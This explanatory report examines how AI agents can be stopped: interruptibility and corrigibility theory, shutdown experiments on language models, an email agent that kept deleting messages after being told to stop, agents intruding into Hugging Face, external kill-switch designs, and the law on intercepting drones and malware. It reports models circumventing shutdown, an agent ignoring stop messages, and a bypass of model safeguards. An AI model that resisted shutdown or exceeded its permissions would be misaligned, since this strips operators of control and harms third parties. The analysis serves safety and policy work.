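An agent that has no plan to resist a stop can still learn to avoid one. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff shut the robot down and carry it inside. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for going outside to about 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners value the outdoor work more.

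Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change that the operator imposes on the robot's behaviour, not as part of the task. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, after many interruptions, it still eventually acts as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its arithmetic. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step they move the estimate towards a target:

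- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the *best* next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action the agent *actually took*

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose a step earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10, and the operator forces a halt worth 0. The Q-learning target is 10, the same as without the halt. The Sarsa target is 1, so the robot lowers its estimate of the value of the step that led to the interruption and takes that step less often.

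Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. They also showed that an idealised agent that can learn any environment with fixed computable rules can be safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense.

The proofs require the robot to ignore some button presses at random, and to ignore fewer as time goes on, because a robot that operators always halt at the same place may never learn what lies beyond it. One schedule that satisfies the proof has the robot ignore a press at step *t* with probability *c*/ln *t*, where *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* = 1, it would still ignore about 7 percent of presses after a million steps. With *c* = 0.01, the rate drops to one in 1,000 after about 22,000 steps. In either case, a robot should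 learn this way only in a simulation or with a second stop that always works.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the work to several agents that learn at once. It says that installing a kill switch "is no technical challenge", and that the difficulty is training an agent not to avoid it. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) add a hostile third party who puts the agent in danger. They find that designers must then trade the agent's chance of eventually learning the best behaviour against its chance of escaping the danger.

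Orseau and Armstrong say that an agent should be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify, for instance through a digitally signed message, which would keep unauthorized people from stopping it.

### Conditions for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what goals to give a highly capable agent so that it would cooperate with its own shutdown button. They set five conditions:

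1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. Any agents it creates obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The third condition matters because an agent that gained from being switched off could deliberately do harm to get people to press the button.

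Simply rewarding an agent for shutting down doesn't work. If it expects a reward of 100 for continuing and 60 for shutting down, it will try to keep people away from the shutdown button. If the shutdown reward is 140, it will try to get them to press the button. A shutdown reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but the reward the agent expects for continuing changes as it works, so the two soon stop matching.

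Soares and colleagues therefore examined *utility indifference*, a technique of Armstrong's that keeps adjusting the reward so that the two outcomes stay equal:

adjustment = expected value of normal work if nobody presses − expected value of shutdown if somebody does

This version makes the agent shut down on command, and the agent won't give up anything merely to change the chance that the button is pressed. But the version fails in two other ways.

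One problem is that the agent has no incentive to make the agents it creates interruptible. If it writes the software for a fleet of construction machines, it won't make even a small effort to ensure that they obey the shutdown button. The adjustment fully makes up for anything that goes wrong in a shutdown, so the agent gains nothing by making shutdown safe.

The other failure arises because the agent judges every plan only by the cases where the shutdown button stays unpressed. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values that plan at 10. It would therefore prefer to build the arm, as if arranging to be shut down after tails made heads more likely.

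Soares and colleagues concluded that no known solution met all five conditions. They also pointed out that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a construction project, which is the problem of finding a safe state.

### Thornley's theorems and his remedy

Soares and colleagues assumed an agent that maximises a numerical score. Thornley proved three results under weaker assumptions, such as that the agent has consistent preferences and thinks at least one step ahead.

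- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one.
- An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- A patient agent will in some cases give up part of its goal now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

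His example for the middle result is an agent that can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer within each length. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent values three facts in a short run exactly as much as three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. It can therefore be neutral about at most six of the 36 pairs, and in the rest it has a reason to care when it stops.

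Developers could try to train the agent to dislike touching the button. Thornley doubts this would be enough, because developers can't currently check whether such a dislike is strong and general enough to hold in new situations.

He proposes giving up *completeness*, the assumption that an agent comparing two options always either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Without it, an agent can have no preference between a short run and a long run, even if either one gains an extra fact. Between runs of the same length, it would still prefer the one with more facts. Such an agent would work competently but have no reason to change how long it runs.

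Thorstad describes a 2026 test of this idea by Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where moving onto a particular square made the game longer. The agents learned to pick the length almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes agents collect much less than they could. If a short game yields one coin and a long game yields ten, an ordinary agent chooses the long game, while a neutral agent averages 5.5 coins. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could offer any number of coins. Yet Cullen and colleagues give the neutral agent a perfect score for usefulness, because they compare it only with the best result for each length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The objection matters most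 for agents that have to decide for themselves how long to work. If the operator sets the length of each run, neutrality about length should reduce what the agent achieves much less.

Thorstad also questions whether the remedy is necessary. Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An AI agent could similarly take a request to stop as evidence that something is wrong. This reasoning is much the same as in the off-switch game and has the same weakness, because it depends on the agent giving people's wishes enough weight, and a misbehaving agent may not.

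In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose the opposite design, an agent whose goal is to be shut down. They argue that they can overcome the objection that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with incomplete preferences and adds a kind of goal whose loss no amount of success on other goals can offset.

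### What carries over to language models

The best-known shutdown experiments on language models suggest that these theories describe such models only loosely. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and answered more problems in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

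Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports a figure as high as 97 percent despite an explicit instruction, apparently from the same experiments. He adds that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This probably explains the higher figure.

Much of this resistance may have been confusion. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that it disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the maths task, and that most of the 13 models showed little sign of resisting. Biyani and colleagues also found much lower failure rates in newer models than the ones in these tests. But an agent that keeps running because it misunderstood its instructions can still harm people.

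Several of the theories' assumptions fail for language-model agents.

- **Stable preferences.** Thornley assumes that an agent ranks two outcomes the same way whatever else is on offer. A model whose resistance drops from about 90 percent to zero after a change of wording has no such fixed ranking. His theorems then don't predict resistance, but nothing else guarantees compliance.
- **Well-founded uncertainty.** The robot in the off-switch game calculates what deferring is worth. A language model produces text, and a sentence such as "I'm not sure about this" needn't reflect any calculation that governs what it does next.
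- **Learning on the job.** Orseau and Armstrong study agents that learn while people interrupt them. A deployed language model usually has fixed parameters, so it would mostly learn to avoid interruption during training. Developers largely train these models with policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safe. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could also record what got it halted last time.
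- **A single agent with a single switch.** An operator may run many copies, and each can start others.

Developers can't avoid the training problem just by discarding every interrupted run. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to bias what an agent learns. In the warehouse, it would remove the rainy trips from the training data, so the robot would overestimate the value of working outdoors.

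The condition about created agents applies most directly to language-model agents, since they routinely start other agents. Soares and colleagues also note that a simple program can easily be made to shut down at the press of a button. The program around a language model is usually simple in this sense, even if the model isn't.

### An inbox and a Mac mini

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, couldn't use her phone to stop an AI agent from deleting her email. She was sorting her email with OpenClaw, which runs an agent on the user's own computer. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. It behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but deleted more than 200 messages after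 she connected it to her main inbox.

Willison (2026) reproduces a Meta AI director's post and describes its screenshot, which shows her repeatedly trying to stop an agent by chat message while it keeps running commands. One command was meant to bin every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. She wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. The agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again.

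AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, so the extent of the loss is less certain than the headline suggests. It also reports Yue's explanation that the program lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarized older parts of a conversation that had grown too long for the model. That explains why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop. The program may have held her messages back until it finished the current batch of work, or the model may have read them and continued.

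The approval rule and the messages Yue sent from her phone both depended on the process that was misbehaving. Ending that process from the computer's operating system worked because it did not depend on the process. Yue was the operator and was close enough to run to the machine, and an outside party would have had neither advantage.

### Controls that don't depend on the agent's goals

Kelly, like Perez, concludes that a stop control has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Yue's experience and the poor results of stop messages in KillBench support his conclusion. Developers can build such controls in several ways, and each guarantees something different.

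| Design choice | What it guarantees | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop held outside the agent's process | The program ends whatever the model writes | The agent can't reach or change the stop |
| Permission that expires unless renewed | The agent halts by a known time, even if nobody can reach it | The agent can't renew its own permission or skip the check |
| Short-lived credentials | The agent loses access to a particular system by a known time | The agent has no other way in |
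| Limits on starting further agents | Responders know the largest number they may have to stop | Every agent runs where the limit applies |
| Reversible steps | People can undo what the agent did before it halted | Somebody notices before the chance to undo runs out |
| Tested handover to a backup | The work continues after the halt | The backup doesn't fail for the same reason as the agent |

A user can stop an agent from outside its process without going to the computer's keyboard. Yue could have had a small separate program on the Mac mini whose only job was to end the agent when she sent a command from her phone. To keep the stop independent, the agent would have to run under an account with no control over that program.

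### Permission that runs out

The chip licences Petrie proposed might take weeks to expire. An agent's program could instead hold a permit that lasts, say, five minutes, and the provider would refuse to run the model without a valid one.

An agent that takes a step every two seconds could take up to 150 more steps, and 75 on average, after somebody decides not to renew a five-minute permit. An agent deleting one email a second could delete up to 300. A fast agent with access to valuable things therefore needs either a short permit or a direct stop in addition to the permit.

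Short permits cause more needless halts. An agent that renews its permit every five minutes does so 288 times a day. If one renewal in 1,000 fails by accident, the agent has about a 25 percent chance of at least one needless halt each day (1 − 0.999²⁸⁸). Requesting a new five-minute permit every minute largely solves this, because a single failed request then doesn't halt the agent. An outage of more than five minutes would still halt every agent at once, as it would with licensed chips.

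Expiring permission suits an outside victim better than any other option in the table, because the victim only has to persuade whoever issues the permits. If 20 copies of an agent need permits from the same provider, all 20 halt when the provider stops issuing them, including any that nobody has found. However, the victim still has to prove its case, and an operator who runs a downloaded model can remove the permit check.

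Short-lived credentials apply the same idea to one system at a time. A key to a company's payment service might last ten minutes, after which the service refuses it. This contains the agent more than it halts it, and it achieves nothing if the agent can request new keys automatically. It also fails if the agent has collected other keys, as OpenAI's agents had in July. Some services check a key only when a connection opens, so they would also need to close old connections when the key expires.

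### Limiting copies and damage

If an agent may start three others, and each of those may start three more, an operator has at most 13 agents to stop (1 + 3 + 9). Allowing five generations of descendants raises this to 364. The program can also tie every new agent's permit to that of the agent that started it, so that halting one halts all its descendants. This would meet Soares and colleagues' condition about created agents without relying on the agent's own goals. It wouldn't cover copies that an agent starts on somebody else's server after breaking in.

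Reversible steps make a late stop less harmful. An email agent can move messages to a bin that empties after 30 days, and a payment agent can queue transfers for an hour before they go out. The command in Yue's screenshot referred to trashing messages, so at least some of hers may have been recoverable. Sending an email or leaking a secret can't be undone, so a program should enforce approval before an agent sends emails or shares secrets, since an instruction in the conversation can get lost.

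Reversibility also changes the calculation in the off-switch game. If the owner can restore the databases from a backup, a bad merger might be worth −2 instead of −20. Acting is then worth 8.8 and deferring 9 − 9.2*e*, so the agent has reason to defer only to an owner who errs less than about 2 percent of the time. That is reasonable, because asking first is worth little when mistakes are easily undone. But a developer who labels an irreversible step as reversible gives the agent a reason to act without asking.

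### Handing the work over

People hesitate to stop an agent if nobody else can do its job. Suppose an agent assigns a delivery company's drivers to routes, and the dispatchers haven't planned routes by hand for a year. Halting the agent at eight in the morning could leave hundreds of drivers waiting, so the manager may let it run until the evening even if it is misbehaving. The decision is much easier if staff have practised with a backup. This could be an older program, a different company's model or the dispatchers themselves, as long as it doesn't rely on the same model or server as the agent.

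The only way to know that a handover works is to do it regularly. Orseau and Armstrong mention scheduled interruptions, such as an hour every night at 2 a.m., as a problem for future work. Their method aims for an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it, and such an agent won't prepare for a halt that it could predict. The program around a language model can handle this more simply, by accepting no new tasks from 1:45 a.m. and saving a record of unfinished ones. Nightly halts would also test the stop 365 times a year, although a quiet night is an easier test than a busy morning.

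### What companies offer so far

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) lists loss of control among the risks Microsoft assesses in its most advanced models, and defines it partly as people no longer being able to reliably shut a model down. This commits Microsoft to looking for the problem, but the definition doesn't specify how to stop a model or how often that method may fail.

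Vendors of business software are selling kill switches, and their claims need the same caution as those of companies that sell drone takeover. A post on the website of ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, said that its AI Kill Switch would not be available for another month or two, although customers had said they couldn't wait. In the meantime, the post recommended that users cancel a running workflow from a menu in the product, which they can do without an administrator. This method relies on the operator's own staff to give the stop command, so one of them has to be watching.

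Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. The project's website also rates how independently agents work on a scale from 1 to 5. Browser agents operate at level 4 or 5, with little human intervention. Business agents are at level 1 or 2 while a company is designing them but reach 3 to 5 once it deploys them. A company that tests its stop only during design therefore tests it on a more closely supervised agent than the one it will have to halt, much as Yue tried her agent on a small inbox before giving it the real one.

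## Who may lawfully intercept or seize another party's machine

A stadium owner who took control of a stranger's drone and landed it would probably break several US federal laws, even if the drone was endangering the crowd. Until December 2025, the same was true of most local police officers. Under US law, whether someone may stop a machine depends mainly on who they are and what permission they have, and much less on whether they have a good reason.

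### What US law forbids

In their 2020 advisory, the FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS warn that a product called a "detection" system may still be illegal to use, because its legality depends on how it works.

| Law | What it forbids | How it applies to a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act | Intercepting the content of electronic communications without a court order or an exception | Reading the commands or video on the drone's radio link; data sent between machines can count as content |
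| Pen register law | Recording or decoding the signalling information around a message | Picking up a drone's serial number from its link |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Entering a computer without authorization to obtain information, or intentionally damaging one, including by sending it a command | Hacking the flight computer or the control link |
| Aircraft Sabotage Act | Damaging, destroying or disabling an aircraft | Bringing the drone down, by whatever means |
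| Aircraft Piracy Act | Seizing control of an aircraft with "wrongful intent" | Takeover, since acting without legal authority could itself show wrongful intent |
| Communications Act | Deliberately interfering with authorised radio communications; selling or using jammers | Jamming the link to the pilot |

Another law, on satellites, may forbid jamming or forging GPS signals.

The first two laws can make it a crime just to look for a drone. Radar, cameras and microphones raise few problems because they sense the aircraft itself, but a receiver that decodes the drone's radio link may be intercepting communications. Private companies can't get a court order under the pen register law, and police can get one only for an ongoing criminal investigation, which is little use when a drone has just appeared over a match.

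The aircraft laws protect a hobbyist's quadcopter as well as an airliner. Snead, Seibler and Inserra (2018) pointed out in *Establishing a Legal Framework for Counter-Drone Technologies*, a report from the Heritage Foundation think tank, that damaging a drone is therefore a federal felony. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) matters most for AI agents because it protects any computer that affects interstate commerce, which in practice means nearly any computer on the internet.

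### Exceptions for drones

Congress made the first exceptions in its defence acts for 2017 and 2018, which gave the Departments of Defense and Energy limited authority to stop drones. A second 2018 law added the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which could protect facilities they had designated, according to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained in *Federal Government Advises on Federal Laws Potentially Violated When Intercepting Drones* (2020) that Congress had set no baseline privacy safeguards.

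The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, extended similar authority to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. It lets them act "notwithstanding" the laws on wiretapping, pen registers, computer fraud, satellites, aircraft sabotage and aircraft piracy. Mike Torphy of the FBI told police that "you're just being allowed to break the law", as Adams (2026), in *Breaking the Law Within the Law*, reported. (Adams contributes to the publication on behalf of DroneShield, which sells counter-drone equipment.)

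An interim rule of 1 July 2026, Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*, sets out who may use this authority and when.

- **Who may act.** Only an agency's own officers and employees may stop a drone. A contractor can maintain the equipment but can't operate it, so a company can't sell drone takeovers to the police as a service.
- **Against what threat.** The officer must reasonably conclude that the drone poses a "credible threat" to people, a large event, critical infrastructure or a prison. Earlier drone flights at the same place aren't enough without some current sign that this particular drone is a risk.
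- **With how much force.** The officer must use the least disruptive method that works and, if time permits, should warn the pilot first. If stopping the drone would endanger the public more than the drone does, the officer must leave it alone.
- **After what training.** The person who presses the button needs a certificate from the FBI's training centre in Alabama and a drone pilot's licence. A supervisor can tell that person to hold back but can't order a stop that the operator considers unjustified.

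The training is a two-week residential course, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Police must also use approved equipment and write a plan for each operation. They must tell the FAA within five minutes of switching on a system for stopping drones, and they have 48 hours to report any drone they stop. Adams puts the maximum civil penalty for unauthorised action at $100,000.

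The drone rule allows an officer to interfere with a drone only when there is good evidence of a threat, which is the opposite of OpenAI's default of pausing. The drone rule makes sense because forcing a drone down needlessly could make it fall on someone.

So far, few agencies can use the new authority. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026. The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so about one in 400 had a trained officer. In October, 29 governors asked for more training places (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). The federal government is also still working out how to assess the equipment. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reported on 9 November that the Department of Transportation had announced a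 joint process for evaluating and deploying it.

The owner of a power station or a stadium still has no authority to stop a drone and might not even be allowed to detect one by radio. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, object that the interim rule lists radar, cameras and microphones as needing no special authority but leaves out radio receivers. A separate FAA proposal would require sites that want a no-fly zone to receive drones' identification broadcasts, a form of radio detection.

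### The law against jamming

The SAFER SKIES Act lets trained police interfere with a drone's radio link. It sets aside some laws that would otherwise forbid this, but not section 333 of the Communications Act, which bans deliberate interference.

The FCC, which regulates radio, tried to close this gap the day after the interim rule came out. It reasoned in *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations* (2026) that section 333 binds any "person", that the federal government isn't a person in this sense, and that those acting under its authority share its immunity. The FCC concluded that the immunity covers local police who use the Act, because they need federal training, approved equipment and federal oversight. Any other local body that jams a drone remains liable.

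Police also need permission to transmit. The FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) grants it for 180 days from 2 July 2026, so it expires at the end of December unless the FCC renews it. The Act's authority for local agencies ends on 31 December 2031.

CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider these decisions and two related ones. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that the FCC can't create an exemption that Congress chose to leave out, and that local police don't qualify for federal immunity because they act independently and not as federal agents. The second argument seems fairly strong, since a local officer decides alone whether to jam. If a court accepted it, trained officers could have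 approved jammers that they couldn't lawfully use.

CTIA also worries about its customers' phones, so it wants police to notify or coordinate with the affected networks before jamming. The industry is in effect asking for an external stop on the jammers too, because it wants the FCC to apply its "stop buzzer" rules, under which somebody must be available to end a transmission that causes interference.

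### Stopping programs on other people's computers

The closest precedents for stopping an AI agent are malware cases. US courts have several times let investigators send commands to infected computers without first asking the owners.

The first case was Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords. It had infected about 378,000 PCs by 2008, according to Krebs on Security (2011), and CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI* gives a later estimate of 2.3 million. In April 2011 the US government brought a civil case against 13 unknown people. The Department of Justice (2011) told the court that investigators had seized five servers that controlled the infected PCs and replaced them with two of their own. When an infected PC requested instructions, the new servers sent it a command to stop running Coreflood.

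The legal basis for acting against Coreflood was an injunction under laws that let courts prevent fraud and illegal interception. The Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size of International* (2011) explains that the court barred the criminals from using Coreflood and authorised the FBI and the US Marshals to enforce the ban through the substitute server.

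The government accepted several limits. It promised not to look at files on the infected PCs, and owners could opt out and keep Coreflood. The command only stopped the program, which started again when the PC restarted, so the servers had to keep resending the command. Investigators later uninstalled Coreflood from about 19,000 computers, but only after the owners had agreed in writing. Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objected that nobody can be sure what a command will do on a stranger's computer.

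Investigators with a court order to take over a machine may still lack the technical means to control it. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) noted that Coreflood was old and, unlike many newer botnets, didn't check who sent its commands. An AI agent that accepts only signed commands would reject those from the police unless they also had the signing key.

Investigators who want a warrant instead of an injunction rely on Rule 41 of the federal criminal procedure rules. Judges could normally issue warrants only for their own districts, and in 2013 a judge in Texas refused to let the FBI hack a computer whose location nobody knew, partly for this reason. Since 1 December 2016 a judge has been able to approve remote access to computers outside the district in two situations:

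- someone has used technical means to conceal where the computer or its data is
- the investigation concerns hacking that has damaged computers in five or more districts

Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the computers' owners. Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the change, warning that it would let the government hack thousands of victims' computers with one warrant. The Justice Department replied that the new rule affected only which judge could issue a warrant, and that investigators still had to show probable cause. That is accurate, but asking one judge instead of dozens makes large operations much more practical.

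The FBI used the five-district provision in April 2021. Hackers had broken into servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program, and left web shells, small programs that let them return. Hundreds of the web shells were still in place weeks after public warnings. With a warrant from a judge in Houston, the FBI sent commands through them to copy each one as evidence and then delete it. The FBI didn't fix the weakness the hackers had used or search for other malware, so the servers might still have been open to attack. Critics objected that owners learned of the operation only afterwards, usually from an email.

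In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program it linked to hackers backed by the Chinese state, from about 4,258 American computers. The FBI did this under nine warrants over roughly five months. It first tested the delete command to check that it wouldn't disrupt the computers' normal functions or collect their contents, and it notified owners through their internet providers. As with the web shells, most owners had no chance to object beforehand.

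PlugX also shows that being able to stop a program is different from being allowed to. In 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, paid $7 for an internet address that infected machines in more than 170 countries were still contacting for instructions. Sekoia could have sent them all a command to delete PlugX, but it offered the method to national authorities instead, partly because it saw legal risks in sending commands to strangers' computers. France used the method first, and the FBI later used it on machines in the United States.

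### Three ways to stop an AI agent

No court seems to have ruled on an outsider's attempt to halt an AI agent, so the answers have to come from these older laws and cases.

| Action | Fairly settled in US law | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| A victim blocks the agent on its own systems | Lawful, apart from any contract with the operator | Whether a web page may carry text designed to halt visiting agents |
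| A victim enters the operator's server to stop it | A crime without consent | Whether a court would excuse it to prevent immediate, serious harm |
| Police stop it remotely under a warrant | Judges have repeatedly approved remote deletion of malware | Whether they can do the same to a legitimate business's agent when nobody intended a crime |

A hotel that finds an agent flooding its booking system with false reservations can refuse the agent's connections, close its account and revoke its keys. In doing so, the hotel controls only its own computers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly authorised companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, but excluded measures that break into someone else's system or substantially harm it. Congress made that law temporary, but a hotel hardly needs a special statute to refuse a connection. If the agent belongs to a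 paying customer, the hotel may still be liable for breach of contract.

The law is less clear about what the hotel may write on its own web pages. The CFAA forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorization by knowingly sending information or a command, and it counts making a program unavailable as damage. Posting a request that agents leave is almost certainly lawful. But a message designed to halt every agent that reads it, like the signals in KillBench, interrupts a program on somebody else's computer. The hotel could reply that the agent came to the page uninvited and that its operator could have prepared it to ignore such text. That is probably the better argument, especially if the message only ends the visit.

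**Entering the operator's server.** Suppose the hotel's technician traces the agent to a rented server, finds a password that the agent left behind, logs in and ends the program. The technician has probably committed a crime under the CFAA, however good the motive, because finding the password doesn't give the technician the owner's permission to log in. The CFAA has no exception for self-defence. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have created one for victims who enter an attacker's computer to disrupt an attack, but neither passed.

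The technician could argue that breaking the law was necessary to prevent something worse. That defence would be weak for a hotel, which can block the agent instead. A hospital whose patients were in immediate danger would have a better case, but it would still depend on the sympathy of a prosecutor or jury.

Victims are often wrong about the source of an attack, which is a reason to prohibit them from striking back, even though the prohibition looks harsh when they are right. Anyone who had wiped the outside sandbox that OpenAI's agents were using would have harmed a second victim. Whether a victim may recover logs from such a machine, as Hugging Face did, also depends on the owner's consent. Access is not unauthorised if the owner allows it, but wanting to stop an intrusion does not replace that permission.

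Victims can also sue under the CFAA for an injunction as well as compensation. In 2010 Microsoft got a federal court order that cut off 277 internet domains used to control a botnet called Waledac. Such an order works against an agent that depends on known domains, but the victim needs lawyers, evidence and a judge willing to act quickly.

Police who know where an agent is running can ask a judge for an ordinary warrant to search the premises and seize the server. If the operator has hidden the agent's location, or the agent has broken into computers in five or more districts, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure may allow remote access.

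The main difficulty is that a warrant requires probable cause to believe there is evidence of a crime, and hacking offences generally require that somebody acted knowingly or intentionally. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being instructed to. If no person intended an intrusion, there may be no crime, even though the victim is harmed just as much. This matters less at the start of an investigation, when the cause is unclear. On 13 July 2026 nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the intruders were its test agents, and a judge would probably have found good reason to suspect criminals. The legal basis weakens once the operator explains what happened, but by then the operator can usually stop the agent without outside help.

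The legal approach used against the Coreflood botnet has much the same gap. That injunction relied on laws against fraud and illegal interception, and an agent that deletes a hospital's records by mistake is doing neither of those things.

The malware cases were also easier because nobody had a legitimate use for the programs the FBI stopped. An AI agent on its operator's server belongs to the operator and may also be doing useful work for other customers. A judge would have to weigh the harm of stopping it, and the operator might demand compensation. Rule 41 covers seizing or copying information. The FBI could fit deletion within the rule by copying each web shell before removing it, but ending a running program and leaving its files in place looks less like a seizure.

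Operations that need a warrant can also be too slow. Judges can approve warrants by telephone, sometimes within hours, but investigators still have to identify the machines, write a command and test it. The FBI needed months for PlugX, while the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted less than three days.

In an emergency, the police might try to act without a warrant. The CFAA exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative and protective activity by police, as FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS note, but the exemption doesn't define what makes the activity lawful. Courts let officers enter a house without a warrant to save someone's life. Letting them shut down a server that is corrupting a hospital's prescriptions would be a fairly small step from there, but apparently no court has taken it.

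Congress has authorized trained officers in advance to stop a drone when they see a credible threat, even where the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would otherwise prohibit it. They can act on the spot, without a judge's approval and without showing that the pilot meant any harm. Similar authority over AI agents would be riskier, because an officer can see which drone to stop, but police could easily shut down the wrong server.

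### Britain and Japan

British law treats victims much as US law does. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer or impair its operation without authorisation, with no exception for a victim who strikes back. Under the Police Act 1997, a senior officer can authorise the police to interfere with property, including computers, when this is necessary and proportionate for preventing or detecting serious crime. Some cases also need approval from a judicial commissioner. A 2021 law lets a constable order a person to land a drone, which works only if the constable can find the pilot.

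Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025 that takes effect in stages up to 2027. It lets specially designated police officers enter a server involved in a cyberattack and neutralise the threat without the owner's consent. An independent commission normally has to approve the operation in advance, but in an emergency the police can act first and notify the commission afterwards. If the server is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister. The armed forces can take part in the most serious cases.

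The Japanese police have to show that leaving the threat alone could cause serious harm to people or property and that they need to act urgently, but they don't first have to prove who was behind it. They could therefore probably act against an AI agent that was breaking into a power company, even if nobody had told it to. This probably wouldn't extend to an agent that was authorised to pay its operator's bills and sent the money to the wrong accounts, because that isn't a cyberattack.

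## Ordering the operator or provider to switch it off

A government can often stop a machine by ordering the company that already controls it to do so. Officials then don't have to take control of the machine themselves, as police do when they take over a drone or FBI agents do when they delete malware from a stranger's computer. They need to know which company to order and have legal power over it, but they don't need a password, signing key or list of copies. The order won't work if the company can't carry it out, and it will achieve little if the company spends a week arguing.

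### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

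The order did not apply to American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Both models were unavailable within hours of the letter, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit.

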